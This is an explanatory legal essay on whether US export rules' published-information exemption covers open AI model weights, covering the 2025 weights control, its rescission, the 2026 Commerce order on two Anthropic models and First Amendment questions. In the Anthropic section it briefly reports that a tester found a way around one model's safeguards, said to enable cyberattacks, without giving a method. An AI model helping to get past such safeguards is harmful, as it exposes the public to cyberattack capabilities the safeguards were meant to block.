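# The published-information exemption: why US export controls may not reach open model weights

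## How US export controls treat published material, and how the test applies to model weights

The published-information exemption places technology and software that anyone can freely obtain outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The exemption matters for artificial intelligence because it may cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, weights determine how it turns an input, such as a prompt, into an output. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed-weight models keep them and offer the model through an app or programming interface. If posting a weights file on a public website counts as publication, a developer can release a very capable model worldwide without applying for an export licence.

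### Jurisdiction, exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the EAR, draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), as it notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An exporter first determines whether BIS has jurisdiction over an item. Under Part 734 of the regulations (*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*), an item within that jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR". These items include everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology.

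An item subject to the EAR does not always need a licence. Whether it does depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items under its jurisdiction that are not on the list are classified as EAR99.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including by email. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

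A "release" occurs only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in an oral or written exchange. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that set the current definitions, BIS explained that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

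The published-information exemption differs from a license exception, which permits export without a licence while the item stays under the EAR. For example, License Exception AIA, which BIS created in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and has since withdrawn, let companies in approved countries receive advanced chips without a licence. Each company had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the approved countries or put them to prohibited uses. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. By contrast, neither the exporter of an exempt item nor the next person to receive it has any obligations under the EAR. Other law still applies. Stony Brook University, in *Publicly Available Information*, warns its researchers that sanctions and contracts can limit what they do even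 with published material.

### The test in 15 CFR 734.7(a)

Under the exemption in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (current to August 2026), unclassified technology or software is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

Information is "unclassified" if the government has not classified it under Executive Order 13526 or a comparable order. A commercial developer's weights will normally meet this condition.

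The examples of how material can become "available to the public" follow the words "such as", so other routes can qualify too. Subscriptions count if any individual can get one, and so do libraries open to the public. Unlimited distribution in any form also counts, including at an open conference or on a website the public can reach. So does submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public. Paragraphs (b) and (c) exclude some encryption software and gun-making files from the exemption.

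"Without restrictions upon its further dissemination" is the part that gives trouble for weights, because many developers attach terms to their files.

BIS adopted this wording in the 2016 rule, intending to simplify the structure without changing the scope. The wording followed the definitions of several multilateral export control regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar has a similar exemption for material "in the public domain". The older guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, included a price test, under which technical handbooks that cost $500 to publish did not count as published if a consultancy sold them for $15,000. The current text has no price limit, so a paid download probably still counts as published if anyone can buy it.

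One commenter on the draft called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS replied that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, and left the provision unchanged.

### Are weights technology or software?

A weights file doesn't fit neatly into either category, software or technology. In January 2025 BIS described AI models as "software programs" and their weights as "numerical parameters", but it put the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models under ECCN 4E091. The E marks a technology entry, while software entries have a D. A June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, also treats weights as technology, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

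Whether openly posted weights count as "technology" or "software" makes no difference, because § 734.7(a) covers both. Arguing that weights are neither would not help the government, because information outside the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, except for the antiboycott rules.

Whether weights count as technology or software does matter when a company keeps them in house. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A laboratory that gives the file to a foreign engineer in San Francisco has therefore made a deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are software closer to object code than to source code. Sending the file abroad is an export either way.

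### Licence terms, gates and leaks

BIS appears never to have applied the dissemination test to the licences under which developers release weights, so whether those licences pass has to be inferred from the regulation's text and BIS's guidance on older media. In the questions and answers accompanying its 2016 rule, both titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS stated that copyright is not a restriction on further dissemination. A contrary reading would exclude copyrighted textbooks, which are published even though their buyers may not print and sell copies.

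That answer covers many licence terms. A licence that forbids using a model for surveillance restricts use but not dissemination. A licence that withholds only copying rights a copyright owner could already withhold leaves the user no worse off than the owner of the textbook. A contract under which every user promises to keep the file confidential, or not to pass it to people in certain countries, is harder to defend, because the promise goes beyond copyright and plainly restricts further dissemination. Such a term seems to defeat the exemption, though a developer could argue otherwise.

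A model released under a standard permissive licence automatically qualifies as published. A LessWrong post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, claims the same of every open-weight model, including Meta's Llama, but Llama's case requires a further step of argument. Meta's own licence permits redistribution with conditions, including an acceptable use policy. The exemption probably still covers Llama's weights, since recipients may pass them on.

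Download gates raise the other half of the test, which is whether the public can get the file. BIS accepts that a library with access controls for physical security is still open to the public. It also accepts a conference with a limited guest list, provided that all technically qualified members of the public are eligible and attendees may take notes. By analogy, a form that asks for a name and an email address and then lets everyone through should not stop the weights from counting as published. A gate is different if staff reject applicants because of their nationality or employer, since some of the public cannot get in. The answer is less clear for a gate that admits only competent researchers. BIS's conference answer favours it, but BIS wrote that answer for gatherings, and the subscription route requires access for any individual who wants it.

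Screening out dangerous users may be responsible, but it can make the EAR apply to a file that would have been exempt if the developer had posted it for everyone.

The status of leaked weights is less settled. When a commenter on the 2016 rule pointed out that the definition did not cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, BIS agreed and replied only that other laws and regulations do. The definition in § 734.7(a) does not depend on who posts the information, so leaked weights that anyone can download can reasonably be considered published. But under the release rules, a person who breaks into a database and transfers controlled technology is the one who causes the release and needs the authorization, even if the file later becomes public.

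### Is the upload itself an export?

Model weights are unpublished until the upload finishes. On a strict reading, a developer in California who uploads them to a server in Frankfurt is sending an unpublished item out of the United States, so the exemption does not cover the transfer. On the other reading, the upload is itself the act of publication, and the EAR do not apply to it.

BIS has sided with the publisher, at least for scientific papers. In its 2016 answers, it considered a researcher who wants to send a foreign journal a paper on technology that needs a licence for every country except Canada. BIS said that no licence is necessary, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". It had given the same answer in its guidance before the 2016 rule.

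BIS does not seem to have issued a statement specifically about uploading model weights. The closest is a remark in its January 2025 rule that its "general practice" is not to require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models. In that remark, BIS did not say when a model becomes open-weight.

The special treatment of encryption software supports the publisher's reading. Under § 734.17, putting certain encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is an export unless the poster takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer. BIS wrote that provision for encryption alone, and would have needed it much less if posting any controlled file online already counted as an export. This is an inference from the drafting, though, and BIS could revise its answers without amending the regulation. Those answers are guidance about journal articles, so a lawyer advising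 on the release of a frontier model might want firmer authority.

The gap is often narrower in practice. If the hosting server is in the United States, the upload never leaves the country, and the file is already public when a user abroad downloads it. Some developers could also rely on § 734.8, which exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's answers extend this to a corporate researcher who has clearance to publish everything but has not yet done so. Fundamental research is research that carries no proprietary restrictions and whose results are ordinarily published, so a laboratory that routinely publishes its work might qualify, but a company that releases one model and keeps most of its weights secret would have more trouble.

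The main legal risk is that a planned release goes wrong. For example, a developer might send the weights to foreign hosting partners a week early, then cancel the launch and never publish them.

### Hosted models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed-weight models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that § 734.7 gives the company "a plausible out", on the grounds that the section exempts software that "has been widely disseminated".

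The section does not support the suggestion, because wide use is not the test. The public must be able to obtain the technology or software and be free to pass it on, and a customer of a hosted model never holds the weights. The best textual argument for the essay is that the section allows publication by subscription, and a hosted service may be open to anyone who pays. But subscribers to a hosted model receive answers to prompts, while journal subscribers receive the articles themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* distinguishes between access to capability, which crosses the border, and the weights, which stay on servers in the United States.

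The essay's main argument is much stronger, but it undermines the suggestion. It holds that hosted access is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS's guidance is consistent with this, since the 2016 answers treat access alone as insufficient for a release, and BIS does not generally control services as such. But if users see nothing of the model, hosted access has not made it public either. Anthropic could argue in the alternative that hosted access is not a release and that it makes the model public, but both cannot be true of the same weights. A user can publish an answer from the model by posting it on the open web, but that frees only the text of the answer from the controls.

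### One file, three routes

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, rescinded the regulations that had created ECCN 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry specifically for advanced model weights. A US developer with a single weights file, unclassified and never released, may therefore need no licence today on any of these routes. The routes differ in whether BIS has jurisdiction, and so in whether it could require a licence.

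If the developer emails the file to a contractor in Lisbon, that is an export of an item subject to the EAR. If the contractor forwards it to a colleague in a third country, that is a reexport, which the EAR also cover. Sending the file with end-to-end encryption that meets the standard in § 734.18 is not an export. But a Portuguese contractor who opens the file receives the technology, and that release needs whatever authorization an export to Portugal would have needed.

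Suppose the developer puts the file on a website where staff check each applicant's employer and country, reject some, and make the rest promise not to share it. The file remains unpublished because the public cannot get it and approved applicants may not pass it on. Each download from abroad is an export that the developer has to assess, like the email to Lisbon.

If instead the developer posts the file on a public site, with no approval step and a licence that allows copying, the weights are published and no longer subject to the EAR. The exemption applies to the information however it is sent. The older BIS guidance treated information available in a public library as exempt even when a customer paid a commercial service for a copy. By the same logic, the EAR no longer applies when the developer emails those weights to Lisbon.

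That freedom covers only the weights the developer posted. If the developer trains the model further in private, the new weights are unpublished. BIS treats manufactured goods similarly. Modifying an existing design creates a new item, and the technology specific to the modification gets its own classification. By analogy, a private fine-tune of an open model would count as unpublished material, even though the original weights are public.

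## The January 2025 rule: controlling closed weights and exempting published ones

Until January 2025, the US control list had no entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one, ECCN 4E091, in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mostly about advanced chips. *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called these the first-ever export controls on AI models. BIS left published weights out of the entry. It also had to decide how to treat unpublished weights that were no better than those anyone could download, and private models that companies had built on open ones.

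### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training, so the term means weights. Operations were the mathematical steps of pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and curating the data did not count.

The technical notes to the entry illustrate the count of operations with a single layer of N weights. Each training example takes 2N operations on the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and 4N on the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Training on D examples therefore takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, a language model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples, where each example is a fragment of text.

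BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored the weights of models below that level all over the world, and foreign sources offered such models too.

If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data to the total. The developer also had to add the operations used to train the generating model, unless that model's weights were published. Suppose a company uses 3×10^25 operations to train a small model, mostly on the unpublished output of a larger one that took 9×10^25 to train. If the larger model is closed, the count is at least 1.2×10^26 and the small model crosses the threshold. The count would probably stay well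 below the threshold if the larger model's weights were published, because it would include only the 3×10^25 operations and those used to generate the data.

An exporter of weights above the threshold needed a licence for every destination, unless License Exception AIA applied. For weights, the exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other favoured destinations, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. It also covered these companies' sites elsewhere, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The company had to store the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines. An American company could therefore have put its weights on its own secure servers in Brazil without a licence, but would have needed one to send them to a Brazilian company.

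BIS would probably have refused that licence. The regulation set a presumption of denial for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. In one part of the preamble, BIS extended that presumption to every application, and in another it promised listed destinations a presumption of approval, but the regulation's text would have governed. The worldwide licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in listed destinations, so a US laboratory could have let most of its foreign engineers handle the file without a licence.

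BIS also extended the control to some weights made abroad, through a foreign direct product rule. Such rules bring foreign-made items under the EAR if they were made with certain US technology or equipment. This one applied to weights that met the definition in 4E091 and came from a facility outside the United States whose main equipment included advanced chips or servers already under US control. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model on that scale without such chips. If a laboratory in Paris had used these chips to train a closed model with 2×10^26 operations, it would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. It would still have needed permission if it had later fine-tuned the model on other hardware.

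If the Paris laboratory had published the weights instead, the control would not have applied, because the foreign direct product rule covered only items described in 4E091, and the notes to that entry excluded published weights.

### Why BIS left out published weights

Note 1 to the entry cites § 734.7 of the EAR, which contains the published-information exemption, and states that 4E091 "does not control" a model's parameters once they have been "published" as defined in § 734.7(a). BIS therefore did not write a separate definition of an open-weight model. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) concluded that many open-weight models would fall outside the control, "depending on the terms of their license".

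BIS gave its reasons in the preamble. It said its "general practice" was not to require a licence for open weights, and cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. BIS did not cite any licensing decision or advisory opinion. The list had never had an entry for weights, so the practice was probably just that BIS had never asked for a licence.

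In its fuller explanation, BIS weighed the benefits of open weights against the risks. It said that small research groups use them to study safety and to build defences against cyberattacks. It also cited small companies with expertise that the leading developers lack. In foreign-language translation, for example, small firms had built many of the best applications on open models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine open models for risks and work on reducing them.

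BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold, so exempting open weights did little to weaken the control in January 2025. BIS also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had private methods that got more out of the same compute.

BIS's arguments for controlling closed weights apply at least as well to a powerful open model. BIS warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all its capabilities, that having the weights makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards, and that a single diversion would be hard to contain because anyone can copy the file. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone that access. BIS's case for exempting published weights depended on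 open models being less capable than the best closed ones at the time, and it would have been much less convincing if an open model had caught up.

### A legal limit or a policy choice?

Note 1 reads as if BIS were only applying existing law. ArentFox Schiff interpreted it that way, explaining that 4E091 left out open-weight models because published technology and software are not subject to the EAR.

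In the preamble, though, BIS treated the exemption as a choice. It found that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks, and said that it and its partner agencies were "not today imposing controls on open-weight models". Citing the NTIA report again, it added that the government would keep monitoring the risks of open-weight models and assess what to do if they grew. It also listed the treatment of open weights alongside the license exceptions as part of the "flexibility" in its worldwide requirement. BIS would have had little reason to weigh the benefits of leaving open weights uncontrolled if it thought it had no power to control them.

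The two accounts are compatible because § 734.7 is itself a BIS regulation. As long as it stood unchanged, published weights were outside the EAR and a list entry could not control them. BIS could propose to change § 734.7, but chose to leave it as it was when the January 2025 rule amended another section of Part 734 to add the foreign direct product rule for weights.

BIS did not mention any limit in ECRA or the Constitution when it explained that choice, so it did not base the exemption on a lack of legal authority. A control on open weights might still have failed a court challenge.

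BIS's discretion is clearest in the notes' other exclusions, which covered certain closed models and certain private derivatives of open ones. Their weights were unpublished, so § 734.7 did not exempt them and BIS could have controlled them. Even after the notes took them off the list, these weights remained subject to the EAR, so restrictions on particular users and uses could still apply.

### The floating threshold and the derivative test

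Note 2 excluded closed models from the control if they were "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", as BIS put it in the preamble. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download.

The note itself compares training operations rather than power. Its threshold, P, is the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model's score on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer than P operations was not controlled, so the entry covered a closed model trained from scratch only if it had used at least 10^26 operations and at least P. In January 2025 the 10^26 threshold was the one that mattered, since BIS knew of no open model above it.

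P can differ from the compute that the open model's developer spent. If a developer used an efficient secret method to train the top open model with 2×10^26 operations, but published methods would need 4×10^26, P would be 4×10^26. BIS also specified that P should not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters could rely on it, though new open releases could raise it.

Because Note 2 compares operations rather than capability, it doesn't always match BIS's reason for it. BIS itself said that closed developers had private methods that produced more capability from the same compute. A closed model could therefore have used fewer than P operations and still been more capable than every open model. Note 2 would have exempted that model from control, even though the argument that nobody would bother to steal it no longer applied.

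The rest of Note 1 dealt with closed models built on open ones. BIS wanted users to be able to fine-tune open models without triggering the control, so it excluded derivatives of published models up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of P, whichever was higher, so the percentage set the limit once P passed 10^26. The preamble gives the first figure as 2×10^25, but the entry itself and ArentFox Schiff both use 2.5×10^25.

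Suppose the most advanced published model used 4×10^26 operations and P equals that figure. The limit for derivatives is then 25 percent of 4×10^26, or 10^26. The table shows how the notes apply to four closed models before and after someone publishes a model that raises P to 10^27. Both derivatives start from the open model that used 4×10^26 operations.

| Closed model | P = 4×10^26 | P = 10^27 |
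|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 3×10^26 operations | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Trained from scratch with 5×10^26 operations | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Derivative with 5×10^25 added operations | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Derivative with 2×10^26 added operations | Controlled | Not controlled |

The larger derivative is controlled at first because it fails both tests. Its added training is over the limit of 10^26 operations, and its total of 6×10^26, counting the original pre-training, is above P. If the company had added the same 2×10^26 operations to a smaller open model that took 10^26 to train, the total would have been 3×10^26. That derivative would still have failed the test in Note 1, but Note 2 would have excluded it because its total was below P.

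One open release thus removes two of the four models from the list, though neither has changed. ArentFox Schiff noted that the scale could "float upwards" with published models. Each open release that raised P above 10^26 would have loosened the control on closed models, and the notes set no upper limit on P.

It also did not matter who published the model. A Chinese laboratory's release could have freed an American company's closed weights from control, and a company with a closed model just above the threshold could have gained from a rival's open release or from publishing an older model of its own. BIS accepted the general result, reasoning that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective once foreign sources offered equivalents. But this let the developer most willing to publish partly determine the scope of a US security control.

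Exporters would also have needed to know P. BIS let them classify their own models using its published guidance, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if those existed. Otherwise, they could ask BIS to classify the models.

### The rescission

Nobody had to apply these tests. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, including the licence requirement for weights. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, and BIS planned to publish a formal notice and later a replacement.

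The announcement did not amend the regulation, and the formal amendment took another eighteen months. Until then, 4E091 stayed in the published text, although BIS had said it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described uncertainty in this period about whether parts of the 2025 rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

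On 19 November 2026 a new interim final rule, mainly about remote access to advanced chips, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS stated in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced". The new rule kept a few of the 2025 provisions on chips, including a license exception for chip manufacturing, but Morrison Foerster confirmed that it removed ECCN 4E091. The foreign direct product rule for weights had applied only to items in that entry, so it no longer covered anything.

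The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights, open or closed, though BIS could list closed weights again. Removing Note 1 didn't change the status of published weights, because § 734.7 already exempted them.

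## How the government could still reach open weights, and what limits it

BIS wrote § 734.7, so it could amend it to keep some published weights under the EAR. According to the eCFR, BIS has amended the section three times since rewriting it in 2016. The section already excludes two kinds of published material from the exemption, certain encryption software and files for making guns, and BIS would probably model an exclusion for weights on one of them.

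### Amending the exemption

Until 1996 the US government treated most encryption software as a munition. President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which excluded it from the exemption for published material. Clinton's executive order justified controlling encryption software on the basis of what it could do, regardless of any information it conveyed. Under these rules, a cryptographer could freely export a printed book of source code but needed a licence to post the same code online.

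That exclusion has since shrunk. The Commerce Department loosened the rules in 2000, after software companies had complained for years and two professors had sued. Published encryption source code is now exempt from the EAR if it meets the conditions in § 742.15(b). Since 2021, the publisher has had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard. Object code is also exempt if it is publicly available and its source code meets those conditions.

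The exclusion for gun files grew out of a dispute over a 3D-printed plastic pistol. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for printing one, and the State Department, which then controlled most firearms exports, told the group to take them down. The group sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish the files. Several states sued to stop the publication. The government was also preparing to move most non-military guns to the Commerce Department's control, where the published-information exemption would have covered the files. Commenters objected, and in January 2020 BIS added the exclusion as § 734.7(c). It covers only files posted online that are ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun, frame or receiver.

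Weights resemble a gun file more than encryption source code, because a user can load weights or a gun file into a machine and get the result without understanding the contents. But BIS can define a gun file by the object it makes. A general-purpose model has many uses, most of them harmless, so an exclusion for weights would need some other boundary, such as training compute or performance on dangerous tasks. BIS used compute in ECCN 4E091 but called it only a proxy.

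An amendment alone would not be enough. With 4E091 gone, the newly covered weights would probably be classified as EAR99, which requires no licence for most destinations. BIS would also have to list them or restrict particular users and uses. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could list models under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet placed elsewhere. BIS used the category in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite imagery.

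Weights already in circulation would also be hard to control. Unless BIS exempted earlier releases, people worldwide would hold controlled files on the day the rule took effect. BIS could act against American hosting sites, but it could do little about copies on foreign computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

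### Acting before publication: the Anthropic letter

Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, and BIS can restrict their export quickly by sending the developer an is-informed letter. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a stated export, with no public rulemaking. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this order the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

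Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. It covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this workaround made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models posed the same problem.

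On 26 June the department partly lifted its restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter removed the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releases. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

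On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had already agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable.

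Commerce had cited two legal authorities, and neither fitted the order well. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

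The other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), an ECRA provision that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the same section, an interagency process with public comment identifies those technologies. Anthropic could have asked when that process had identified its models.

A more basic doubt was whether Anthropic exported anything by letting foreigners use a hosted model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that authority.

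Commerce might have replied that users can "distil" a model by training another one on its outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed that the directive exceeded ECRA. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for the court to vacate. The outcome does not seem to have been reported, and it is unclear whether any judge ruled on the merits.

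### Could a letter stop an open release?

A developer about to post its weights could not rely on the argument about hosted access, because it would be handing over the file itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

The developer's better defence is § 734.7, the published-information exemption. A letter under § 744.22 can cover only items subject to the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) provides for controls under the EAR, so it does not obviously let BIS override an exemption in those regulations. If posting a file is itself publication, the developer could lawfully post the weights even after receiving a letter. BIS has accepted that posting counts as publication only for journal papers.

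Even so, a letter would probably stop most companies. A wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and few executives would risk that by relying on old guidance about journals. Anthropic complied at once with an order that had a weaker legal basis.

The government would also have to learn of the release in time. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, already evaluates frontier models before deployment under agreements with the major laboratories. A laboratory without such an agreement could publish a model before BIS knew it existed.

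Hoefer also notes that BIS has not openly chosen between two approaches. It could control a model only if the model adds materially to what adversaries can already get, or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. The floating threshold in the January 2025 rule attempted the first approach, which would leave most open-weight releases uncontrolled because only a model better than the existing open ones would add much. The second approach is easier to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer concedes that there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

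### Restricting Americans instead of files

BIS can also regulate some conduct by US persons that involves items outside the EAR. ECRA lets it control activities relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services, among a few other things. BIS uses this power in § 744.6, which requires US persons to get a licence before they "support" certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence users. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States.

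Section 744.6 applies regardless of the item's status, so it can restrict work on weights that the published-information exemption covers. For example, an American engineer would need a licence to fine-tune a freely downloadable model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, because the work is a service to a prohibited user. In May 2025 BIS warned that the section could also apply to cloud companies that rent out computing power for training models, if they know that a model is for such a user.

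Posting the original weights is much harder to describe as support. Several of the activities that § 744.6 covers involve moving items between or within foreign countries. The broadest activity it covers is performing a contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist a prohibited end use or user. A developer who posts a file for everyone has no contract with the agency that later downloads it, and usually no specific knowledge of it. BIS can also send letters under this section, so it could tell a developer that a planned release might amount to support. But it would have to connect the release to one of the activities in ECRA, and a general worry that hostile governments download open models would be a weak basis for that connection.

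### New legislation

Congress could give BIS clear authority. In 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have amended ECRA to authorise controls on exports of AI systems and on related activities by US persons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority, but the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on exporting AI technology to China. Read broadly, the ban would cover a public upload that people in China can download.

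The Remote Access Security Act would do less, because it concerns remote access to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not subject to the EAR. Someone who downloads the weights does not need remote access anyway.

Explicit authority would help BIS in court. Judges sometimes require a clear statement from Congress before they let an agency make a decision of great economic and political importance, and creating a licensing system for open models might be such a decision. But Congress would still need to write a rule that applied to publication, because if it only added AI models to the subjects BIS may control and left § 734.7 alone, open weights would stay exempt until BIS changed the regulation.

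Congress could bypass export law by requiring safety testing before any release, at home or abroad, which would make § 734.7 irrelevant. An essay in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that open and closed developers should have the same duties to reduce risk. The essay was responding to a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials had suggested those restrictions after alleging that Chinese laboratories had distilled American models. Export controls are a poor tool for keeping Chinese models out, since the weights are coming into the United States.

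### Are weights speech?

A licence requirement for publication could also violate the First Amendment. The closest precedents are two encryption cases from the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. A federal district court held that source code is speech and that requiring a licence before publication was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, 2–1. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion with too little court oversight. They expressly did not rule on object code. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place, so the panel's decision is not binding.

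Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The trial court ruled against him, holding that source code is mostly functional and only occasionally expressive. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges must also consider what the code does, and that national security could justify some regulation. It sent the case back to be considered under the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional. *Junger* is still good law in that circuit, though it gives publishers less protection than *Bernstein* did.

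Both decisions depended on the fact that people read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that limits on transmitting weights target what weights do, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for instance, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech. The Lawfare essay also argues that a model's output is not a message from its creators, who often disagree with it, but accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

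Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity. If they are pure speech, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The essay acknowledges that the point is contestable.

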